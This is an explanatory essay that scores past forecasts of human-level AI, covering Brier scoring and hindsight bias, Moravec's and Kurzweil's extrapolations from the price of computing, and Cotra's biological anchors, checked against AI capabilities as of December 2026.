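# Predictions about AI made between 2000 and 2015, scored: programmers, AI researchers and trend extrapolators

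## Who made the predictions, and how a dated prediction can be scored

People have made predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the field got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Most of the predictions published between about 2000 and 2015, in books, blogs, interviews and surveys, concerned human-level AI, meaning a machine able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Many researchers call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to distinguish it from programs that do one job well. Some forecasters expected it by the 2020s, some thought it would take centuries, and a few said it would never come. As of December 2026, many of the earlier dates have passed. Even the predictions with distant dates can begin to be tested, because someone who expects human-level AI to take centuries also expects it not to arrive in the next twenty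 years.

### Three groups of forecasters

Practitioners build software or computing systems for a living and argue from that experience. They know how slowly large programs grow and how far a working demonstration is from a reliable product. AI researchers work on the methods, so they know what current methods fail at. Trend extrapolators predict when future AI will arrive by extending a measured trend, usually in the price or speed of computing. They most often use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

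Besides the curve, the extrapolator's argument needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and the assumption that people who own that much computing will work out how to make it intelligent. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that this assumption rests on the forecaster's own judgement, however solid the curve. Practitioners and extrapolators disagreed mostly about this assumption, and few of them disputed the price of chips.

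Some forecasters were both AI researchers and trend extrapolators. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) noted only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 in a collection of 65 individual forecasts. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. Both were AI researchers who reached their dates by asking when computers would match the computing power of a brain. Because a job title is a poor guide to how somebody reasoned, it is better to sort predictions by their arguments.

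Any of the three kinds of expertise may not help with predicting dates. Armstrong and colleagues summarise research on expert performance that links good judgement to repeated tasks and quick feedback. Weather forecasters have both, but someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI does so once or twice in a career and may not live to see whether the forecast was right.

### Why doubt looked reasonable in 2005

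A doubter in 2005 could point to fifty years of missed dates. The Dartmouth organisers proposed in 1955 that ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" on machines that use language, form concepts or improve themselves. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

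Some of the most quoted promises are shakier than these. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he said people would keep the advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky had promised a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, whose author also called Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists disagreed about when adult human-level machines would arrive: 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

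Governments cut funding after AI research disappointed them. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that it could not foresee useful machine translation of scientific text, and the government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 the Lighthill report led Britain to end support for AI research in all but two universities.

The second boom came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. The best known, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Senior researchers warned of an "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, and in the late 1980s the market for expert systems and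 the special machines that ran them collapsed. The collapse showed that success on one narrow task need not carry over to others. But most of the excitement had been about products to sell. As Muehlhauser reads the history, hardly anyone in the 1980s was promising human-level AI, so the bust is weaker evidence about long-range forecasts than people often suppose.

In 2005, neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, gave doubters little reason to change their minds. Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that simple versions could not do certain things, and funding dried up. Interest returned in the 1980s, but the best-known practical success by the end of the century was reading handwritten digits, such as those on bank cheques. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data and lies behind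 most AI progress since 2012, had not yet produced convincing results. In 1963 the information theorist Claude Shannon had called the neural approach important, with "a long-range future", but expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two, and in 2005 that still seemed a fair description.

A doubter who reasoned from this record was using a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar in order to estimate how likely an event is. The class was smaller than it seemed, which limited how much weight it deserved. Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973, and only five of the 65 forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists. Those five amount to one generation's mistake, made by people who knew each other. The stronger reason for doubt was that in 2005 nobody could show a method that learned to do many different things.

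### Four kinds of claim

Simon's chess prediction names an observable event and a deadline, so anyone can mark it right or wrong once the deadline passes. A more careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Good came close to this in 1959 with a guess of "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. A full distribution shows the probability that the forecaster gave to any period, including one that ends today.

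A prediction of "not for centuries", such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "centuries or millennia", has neither a deadline nor odds. It can still be tested, because it puts a low probability on the next couple of decades, and one can estimate how low.

A prediction of "never" gives an event a probability of zero at every date, so a single success would refute it but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Arguments for "never" often rest on a more modest claim that people can check. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence about itself, the kind that Kurt Gödel used in a theorem about the limits of formal proof. This argument puts no limit on what a machine can do in practice. Armstrong and colleagues extract a weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced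 AI systems. Experience can settle that prediction, though Lucas might not have accepted it as a version of his argument.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual way to grade probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. In the form most people now use, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For several forecasts one takes the average:

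Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p the probability and o the outcome. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his original scale runs from 0 to 2.) Suppose a forecaster made four predictions in 2005, all due by 2015.

| Prediction | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
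|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | happened | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | happened | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | did not happen | 0.36 |
| D | 20% | did not happen | 0.04 |

The average is 0.125. A colleague with the same hunches who rounded each one to certainty would predict that A, B and C will happen and D will not. That colleague would get three out of four right and score 0.25, because the one miss scores 1 and the other three predictions score 0. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would also score 0.25.

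Forecasters therefore can't improve their expected score by claiming more certainty than they have. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30. Lower scores are better, and any number other than 70% gives a higher expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

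A score means little without a baseline. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could do no better than to say 30% every day, which would score 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19. There is no comparable record for AI from which to calculate a baseline. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives the missing baseline as one of the main reasons we can learn so little from old long-range forecasts, because a person can build a good record by predicting only easy things.

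Calibration is a separate quality, the match between stated confidence and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In a longer series that Brier tabulated, it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecast put the chance at 80% or more. The forecaster was overconfident at the top of the scale, though still right that rain was more likely on those days than on the rest. Checking calibration takes dozens of forecasts, and most people who made public statements about AI made only one or two, so one can check it only for the few who left long lists or for a group taken together.

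### Scoring a prediction that is still open

An open prediction is one whose date has not yet come. It can be scored only on the probability it implied for the period up to now. If someone said in 2008 that human-level AI was "many centuries" away, we can read that as even odds that it arrives within 300 years, and assume the same chance every year. The chance of arrival within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/300). For the 18 years to 2026, this gives 1 − 2^(−18/300), or about 4%.

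Both assumptions are guesses about what the speaker meant, so it is worth seeing how far the figure moves.

| Reading of the phrase | Chance within 18 years |
|---|---|
| Median wait of 100 years, constant yearly chance | 11.7% |
| Median wait of 200 years, constant yearly chance | 6.0% |
| Median wait of 300 years, constant yearly chance | 4.1% |
| Median wait of 1,000 years, constant yearly chance | 1.2% |
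| 90% sure of more than 100 years, constant yearly chance | 1.9% |
| Median wait of 300 years, yearly chance growing in proportion to time elapsed | 0.2% |

The readings vary widely in relative terms, but all are below 12%. A person could exceed that bound with a more unusual view, such as a 15% chance of an early breakthrough and otherwise a very long wait. Saying only "many centuries" would leave out the interesting part of that view, the chance of an early breakthrough.

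Suppose an optimist in 2008 had expected a median wait of 20 years, again with a constant yearly chance. That implies a 46% chance of human-level AI by 2026, compared with the sceptic's 4%. If it has not arrived by then, the sceptic scores 0.002 and the optimist 0.22. If it has, the sceptic scores 0.92 and the optimist 0.29. The evidence is more lopsided than those scores suggest. Non-arrival was 1.8 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the optimist's. Arrival would have been 11 times as likely on the optimist's view. Each year without human-level AI therefore supports the sceptic only slightly, while its arrival would count heavily against the sceptic.

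The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities when the event happens. A forecaster who gave it 4% scores 0.92 and one who gave it 0.4% scores 0.99, although the second thought it ten times less likely. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them clearly. For very confident sceptics, the raw probability is also worth looking at.

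### Vague words, selective memory and hindsight

Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to scoring a prediction. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked and was somewhat too high. He also quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else. John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop, told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the prediction could hardly be wrong.

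Words for probability are just as ambiguous. In 1951, a board of US intelligence officials agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a member of the board, asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent later proposed that "probable" should mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. Someone writing a blog post in 2006 had not agreed to these definitions, but they offer a defensible way to turn "probably" into a number, as long as the scorer also calculates results for both ends of the range.

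Even when forecasters give a plain year, they may mean different things by it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) compares two researchers who answered the same interview question about machines "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that works on the same principles as a human mind, regardless of its abilities. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a machine that can do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. Forecasters also differ in whether their "predicted year" is when AI becomes more likely than not or when it seems almost certain.

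The forecasts that survive are not a representative sample. Optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish a date, and short-range predictions get more attention than long-range ones. AI Impacts guesses that such effects make recorded dates earlier by years or even decades. The collection of 65 forecasts also draws heavily on a few groups, with 46 coming from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single interview series in 2011 and 2012. Writers also select from the forecasts that survive. Muehlhauser observes that those who think long-range forecasting works list the prescient cases, while those who think it hopeless list the bad failures. A fair comparison has to include hits and misses from both sceptics and enthusiasts.

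Hindsight bias is harder to guard against because the person judging does not notice it. Fischhoff (1975) found that knowing how an episode had ended led people to rate that ending as having been more likely, and that they were largely unaware of this effect. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records one successful replication and two failures. People may also be able to correct for the bias. In one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it a 59% chance on average, and 49% when the experimenters then asked them to judge as if they did not know.

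Armstrong and colleagues judged the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955, and by that standard it looked good. The Dartmouth group had built computers, worked on the theory, and broken the problem into sensible parts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field in 1965, had no background in AI. A careful reader of the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, but he turned out to be much closer to the truth. A forecast's reasoning should therefore be graded separately from its accuracy, since a reasonable forecast can still be wrong and others come true by luck.

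### The yardstick: AI in December 2026

Mathematics has advanced the most. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, then formalised and verified it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a release page from the rival company Anthropic, reports that its new model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

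In software, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation group METR expresses this ability as a time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the human completion time of tasks that a model solves half the time. The same tenfold increase can be harder at longer horizons. Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The measure works less well at the top end, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

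Ordinary office work lags behind both. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the office of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Robotics also lags behind software. Anthropic lists completed software migrations among its new model's achievements, but reports only "substantial progress" on robotics evaluations.

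There is no agreement on whether human-level AI has arrived, or when. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society notes, and no generally accepted test exists. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), specialists disputed the claim. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick described Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI".

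If human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, current models fall short, because they cannot yet meet one research group's standard for an employee. Nilsson's definition, AI that can do 80% of human jobs, is even further off because so many jobs require manual work. A forecaster who meant a machine that proves famous theorems and writes large programs would have a good case that it already exists.

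## Dating human-level AI from the price of computing, 1998 to 2005

Trend extrapolators gave the most exact dates for human-level AI. They looked for the year in which a fixed sum of money would buy as much computing as a brain does, and then added however long programmers would need to write the software. As a formula:

year of human-level AI = Y + D × log₂(B / C) + L

B is the brain's operations per second, C is the operations per second the money buys in the starting year Y, D is the time it takes computing per dollar to double, and L is the delay for software. The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. The roboticist Hans Moravec did the most to develop the method, and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil made it famous.

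### From the retina to the brain

Moravec came to the method because his computers were too slow. In the 1970s he was working on robot vision at Stanford, where John McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for full intelligence and lacked only the right programs. Moravec's computer took hours to match the views from two cameras, which a person does in a fraction of a second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes his attempts to measure this gap. He first counted switching operations in the brain and estimated about 10¹² operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started from the retina and got 10¹³, and in 1998 he raised the figure to 10¹⁴.

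In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot-vision programmers can copy what the retina does, which is to detect edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and his estimate was a tenth as large. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

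Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support for his figure.

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), which the journal published with the paper, contains objections from Hanson and several other readers, along with Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical, because it is flat and highly optimised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals between groups of about 100 cortical neurons and arrived at 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec conceded that the retina might be a misleading guide, but thought the error could go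 either way.

A hundredfold disagreement sounds fatal, yet it moves the date surprisingly little. In 1999 Moravec judged that a typical personal computer needed to be about a million times more powerful to match a brain. Starting from there, these are the years in which an ordinary computer gets there:

| Brain's operations per second | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
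| 10¹³ | 2016 | 2024 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2026 | 2039 | 2052 |

Multiplying the brain estimate by 100 delays the predicted date by 7 to 13 years. The doubling time matters more, because if it is twice as long, so is the whole wait. Moravec reported that it had fallen from two years in the period after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and about a year in the late 1990s. In his 1998 paper, he expected home computers to reach brain-level power "before 2030". In *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about a year later, he expected the gap between computers and the brain to close in 30 or 40 years and a robot with human intellectual abilities to arrive by 2040.

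### Why Moravec allowed almost no delay for software

Others who used this method allowed time to develop the software after the hardware arrived. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1988 prediction by David Waltz, who expected the hardware in 2017 and thought the AI might take another twenty years. In 2015, the AI researcher Richard Sutton estimated a 50% chance that the software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware, and so a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

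Moravec set L close to zero because he thought slow computers explained most of AI's disappointing history. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved from shared mainframes to minicomputers and then to personal workstations, and each move to a cheaper machine cancelled the gain in speed. Their programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, barely the power of an insect on Moravec's scale. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles along highways. Chess programs improved throughout the whole period because sponsors lent chess programmers their biggest computers.

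This is a good answer to people in 2005 who doubted the forecasts because of fifty years of missed dates. If the computers used for AI got no faster for thirty of those years, the missed dates are much weaker evidence about what happens once they do.

Robin Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec's examples came from vision, speech and chess, which AI researchers had long regarded as limited by computing speed. Many of them had deliberately chosen other problems, which they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson questioned why faster chips would help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He hoped a commercial robot industry would do the slow work of gathering that knowledge.

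When pressed further, Moravec wrote down a small model. A thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and full AI arrives in year 20, when the standard machine reaches 10⁸ MIPS. If the funder dismisses all but ten researchers and gives each of them a supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14, though Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries. Hanson answered that nobody could calculate L without also knowing the number of experiments, their cost, and how both depended on the number of researchers.

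### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upwards. The graph covered five technologies, which were mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over. In his "law of accelerating returns", he extended the pattern to evolution and technology in general, arguing that each advance supplies better tools for making the next, so the rate of growth increases.

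The mathematics is in an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then added the resources that people spend on computing, N = c₃e^(c₄t), which also grow exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution, apart from a constant factor, is

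W = exp[(c₁c₂c₃ / c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. The weak point is c₂, which has to stay constant. Each unit of computing and spending must yield as large a proportional gain in knowledge in 2030 as it did in 1930, even if engineers have already made the easy improvements. Kurzweil did not measure knowledge separately. His evidence was that a double exponential fitted the past prices:

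operations per second for $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

Kurzweil estimated that simulating what each region of the brain does would take 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹. He used the lower figure. Under the formula, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, though his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, gave the year as 2019. The same amount buys 10²⁶ operations per second, enough for ten billion brains, around 2049.

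He expected human-level AI in 2029, about six years after he expected the hardware to be cheap. He thought that was enough time to develop the software because people's understanding of the brain, his main source for it, was also growing exponentially. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He predicted that by 2045 people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he called the singularity. He also bet money that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

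The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had used the word "singularity" this way before him. In 1993 Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) quotes Vinge as saying he would be surprised if it happened "before 2005 or after 2030".

### What happened to the price of computing

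Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had exceeded that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers wired together for about $6 million. In 1998 he said the largest supercomputers would pass his new figure of 10¹⁴ within a decade, and IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ in 2008.

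Graphics cards are the fairest comparison for the $1,000 machine, because they do most of the arithmetic when AI runs on a home computer. The table compares Nvidia's launch prices and rated peak speeds for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with Kurzweil's formula for the same year.

| Card | Launch price | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti (2017) | $699 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 8-fold |
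| RTX 3080 (2020) | $699 | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 27-fold |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | $1,599 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 100-fold |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | about 960-fold |

The 1988 forecast of 10¹³ operations for $1,000 by 2030 came true by 2017. Moravec later remembered the price in that forecast as $10,000, which would make it easier to meet. The 1998 forecast of 10¹⁴ before 2030 is also about right, because AI programs can use less precise 16-bit numbers, and on those the 2022 card reaches 10¹⁴ per $1,000. This comparison favors the forecast, since it uses the card's peak rating instead of a measured speed and leaves out the price of the rest of the computer, but an error of two or three times doesn't matter much for a forecast made 24 years earlier.

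Kurzweil's double exponential failed. His formula assumes that growth keeps accelerating, but 32-bit speed per dollar took more than four years to double between 2017 and 2025. Using 4-bit numbers, about the least precise in AI programs, narrows the gap, but the 2025 card still falls about 60-fold short. The 2049 figure is affected most. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ operations takes 40 doublings, which at two years each, starting in 2022, would end in about 2102.

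Chip engineers had foreseen part of this. For decades they relied on Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM. As a transistor shrinks, its voltage and current can shrink in proportion, so a chip can run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. This stops working when the voltage gets so low that transistors leak current even when switched off. Chips reached that point around 2005, and processor clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second. By then lecturers were teaching undergraduates to expect this. Someone who studied only Kurzweil's curve could not have known, because past prices did not show how close the limit was.

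Moravec discounted such warnings because similar ones had been wrong before. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers published many articles explaining why chips could not shrink much further, citing causes such as heat, leakage and stray radiation. Chips then improved faster than before, using solutions that already existed in laboratories while the engineers worried about the processes they were running. When a new round of articles appeared in 1996, Moravec treated it as a repeat.

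Computing kept getting cheaper for decades, as Moravec predicted, even though single processors stopped getting much faster, as the engineers expected. Designers achieved this by putting thousands of simple processors side by side, as graphics cards do. This design suits neural networks, which mostly do multiplications that a chip can carry out at the same time. The systems architect Dan Clemmensen, one of Moravec's 1998 commentators, had objected to his assumption that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. Moravec granted that graphics hardware was a strong counterexample, but suggested that "even there the advantage may be fleeting". The advantage lasted, which is partly why his forecast proved correct.

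### Scoring the dates

Moravec's near-term forecasts tested his assumption that ability follows hardware, and the results were poor. He expected that by 2010 "universal robots" with about 5,000 MIPS, the mental power of a lizard, would be able to vacuum, dust, carry parcels and take out the rubbish. A good desktop computer of 2010 had several times that power, but no such robot was on sale. His more modest forecast of mass-market robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 came true early, with the Roomba in 2002. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) had already admitted that the household robots he expected in 1988 had not appeared, and guessed that his new schedule was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

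He was more accurate about the order in which machines would gain human abilities. He compared AI progress to water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 2026 AI proves theorems that mathematicians could not, while robotics lags well behind. Social interaction was the exception, since computers could hold a fluent conversation before robots could reliably tidy a room. It is too early to score his prediction that the water would cover the highest peaks by about 2048, or his prediction about robots in 2040.

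Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is also still open. He didn't expect the cheap hardware until 2023, so the lack of human-level AI in December 2026 is only weak evidence against it. But his standard, "everything that any human being can do", includes plumbing and nursing, which makes it much higher than a standard of nearly all intellectual work. Current models haven't met even the lower standard. His 2045 forecast has lost much of its support because he based it on a double exponential that has already broken down.

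Vinge's window has four years left. If "surprised" means a 10% chance that the event would fall outside that window, and he spread the rest evenly across it, he implied a chance of about 81% by the end of 2026. If superhuman intelligence in his sense has not arrived by then, his Brier score will be about 0.66. Giving the later years more weight would improve his score somewhat. Even so, the wait has hurt his score more than Kurzweil's, because Vinge's window opened so early.

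Moravec and Kurzweil also misjudged who would pay for the computing. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so AI would have to wait for the $1,000 machine. Instead, companies built data centres costing billions of dollars to train single models, which makes sense because they can run any number of copies afterwards. In the same paper, Moravec had described how large computers at the factory would learn from big training sets and the makers would copy the results into cheaper machines, but he didn't apply this idea to the economics. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have the right year even though the cheap computers he relied on came late.

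### Three unknowns

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the method altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote his criticism as an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988. The arrival date, he argued, depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which one can plot;
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure;
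- how much computing power an AI needs at a given level of knowledge, about which we know almost nothing.

The computing an AI needs falls as knowledge grows, and AI becomes possible once the computing available rises to meet it. Moravec could plot only the computing available. The brain's 10¹³ operations are a single data point, the amount evolution happened to need with its own very different methods, and AI need not become possible at that level. Yudkowsky thought a skilled designer could manage with less. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do almost everything in parallel. A fast chip can imitate parallel work one step at a time, but slow parallel parts can't in general imitate a long chain of steps.

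Yudkowsky's criticism of the method is sound, but it's unfair to Moravec, because it says he predicted strong AI for about 2010. In the comments under the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the original sentence from *Mind Children*, which says only that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 computer would by 2030. The independent writer Gwern Branwen, discussing the 1998 paper, read Moravec as saying that research could start in earnest once the computers were affordable, but not how long it would then take.

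That reply shows that Moravec did not predict AI for 2010, but it makes him sound more cautious than he was. Ten years after his 1988 book, he wrote that it had predicted "humanlike performance" in personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. In the model he sent Hanson, AI arrives in the same year as the hardware. He treated sufficient computing power as a precondition for AI when only expensive machines had it, and as very nearly enough to produce AI once cheap machines did.

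How much the missing knowledge matters compared with hardware depends on the problem. Christiano compared a chess program that won a world championship in 1995 with modern ones. Modern software would have won that tournament with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. But better software mattered more for matching the chess programs of 2015, because the old programs gain little from extra speed. Wood passes on a calculation that an Apple II from 1977 running a 2007 method would factor a 75-digit number in three years, while a 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 method would take ten.

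The same uncertainty affects forecasts that treat the hardware date as the earliest possible one. Tyler, in *How long before superintelligence?*, expected desktops to reach brain-level computing around 2020 and took such dates as a lower bound, since the software would still have to be developed. But Wood observed in 2008 that good enough software might run on the hardware people already had. Hardware dates could therefore be too late as well as too early.

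Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, defended extrapolation in the same comments. He wrote that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so forecasts should give the most attention to computing. The years since 2012 largely support this. AI improved as companies bought more computing, which was Moravec's central claim in 1998. But Moravec did not foresee which software would use that computing. He told Sandberg that more specialised ways of learning seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots.

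### Biological anchors

The fullest version of the method is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors". Cotra put numbers on all three of Yudkowsky's unknowns. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing power needed to run a brain, whereas Cotra estimated the total number of operations needed to train an AI that can do what a brain does.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) explains how Cotra's report worked and checks it against the next five years. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra estimated how many human-level AI would need by taking a weighted average of several biological estimates. Some started from the computing in a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computing done by animal brains during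 evolution. She then projected how fast higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would close the gap. Her median date for human-level AI was in the early 2050s.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the review, judges that date about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. Counting hardware and algorithms together, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had projected about 3.6-fold. Closing a gap of around twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own median was later than this calculation suggests because she did not expect spending to keep multiplying at the early rate.) Her projections for spending and chip prices were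 close, so the part of the forecast most similar to Moravec's curve held up best.

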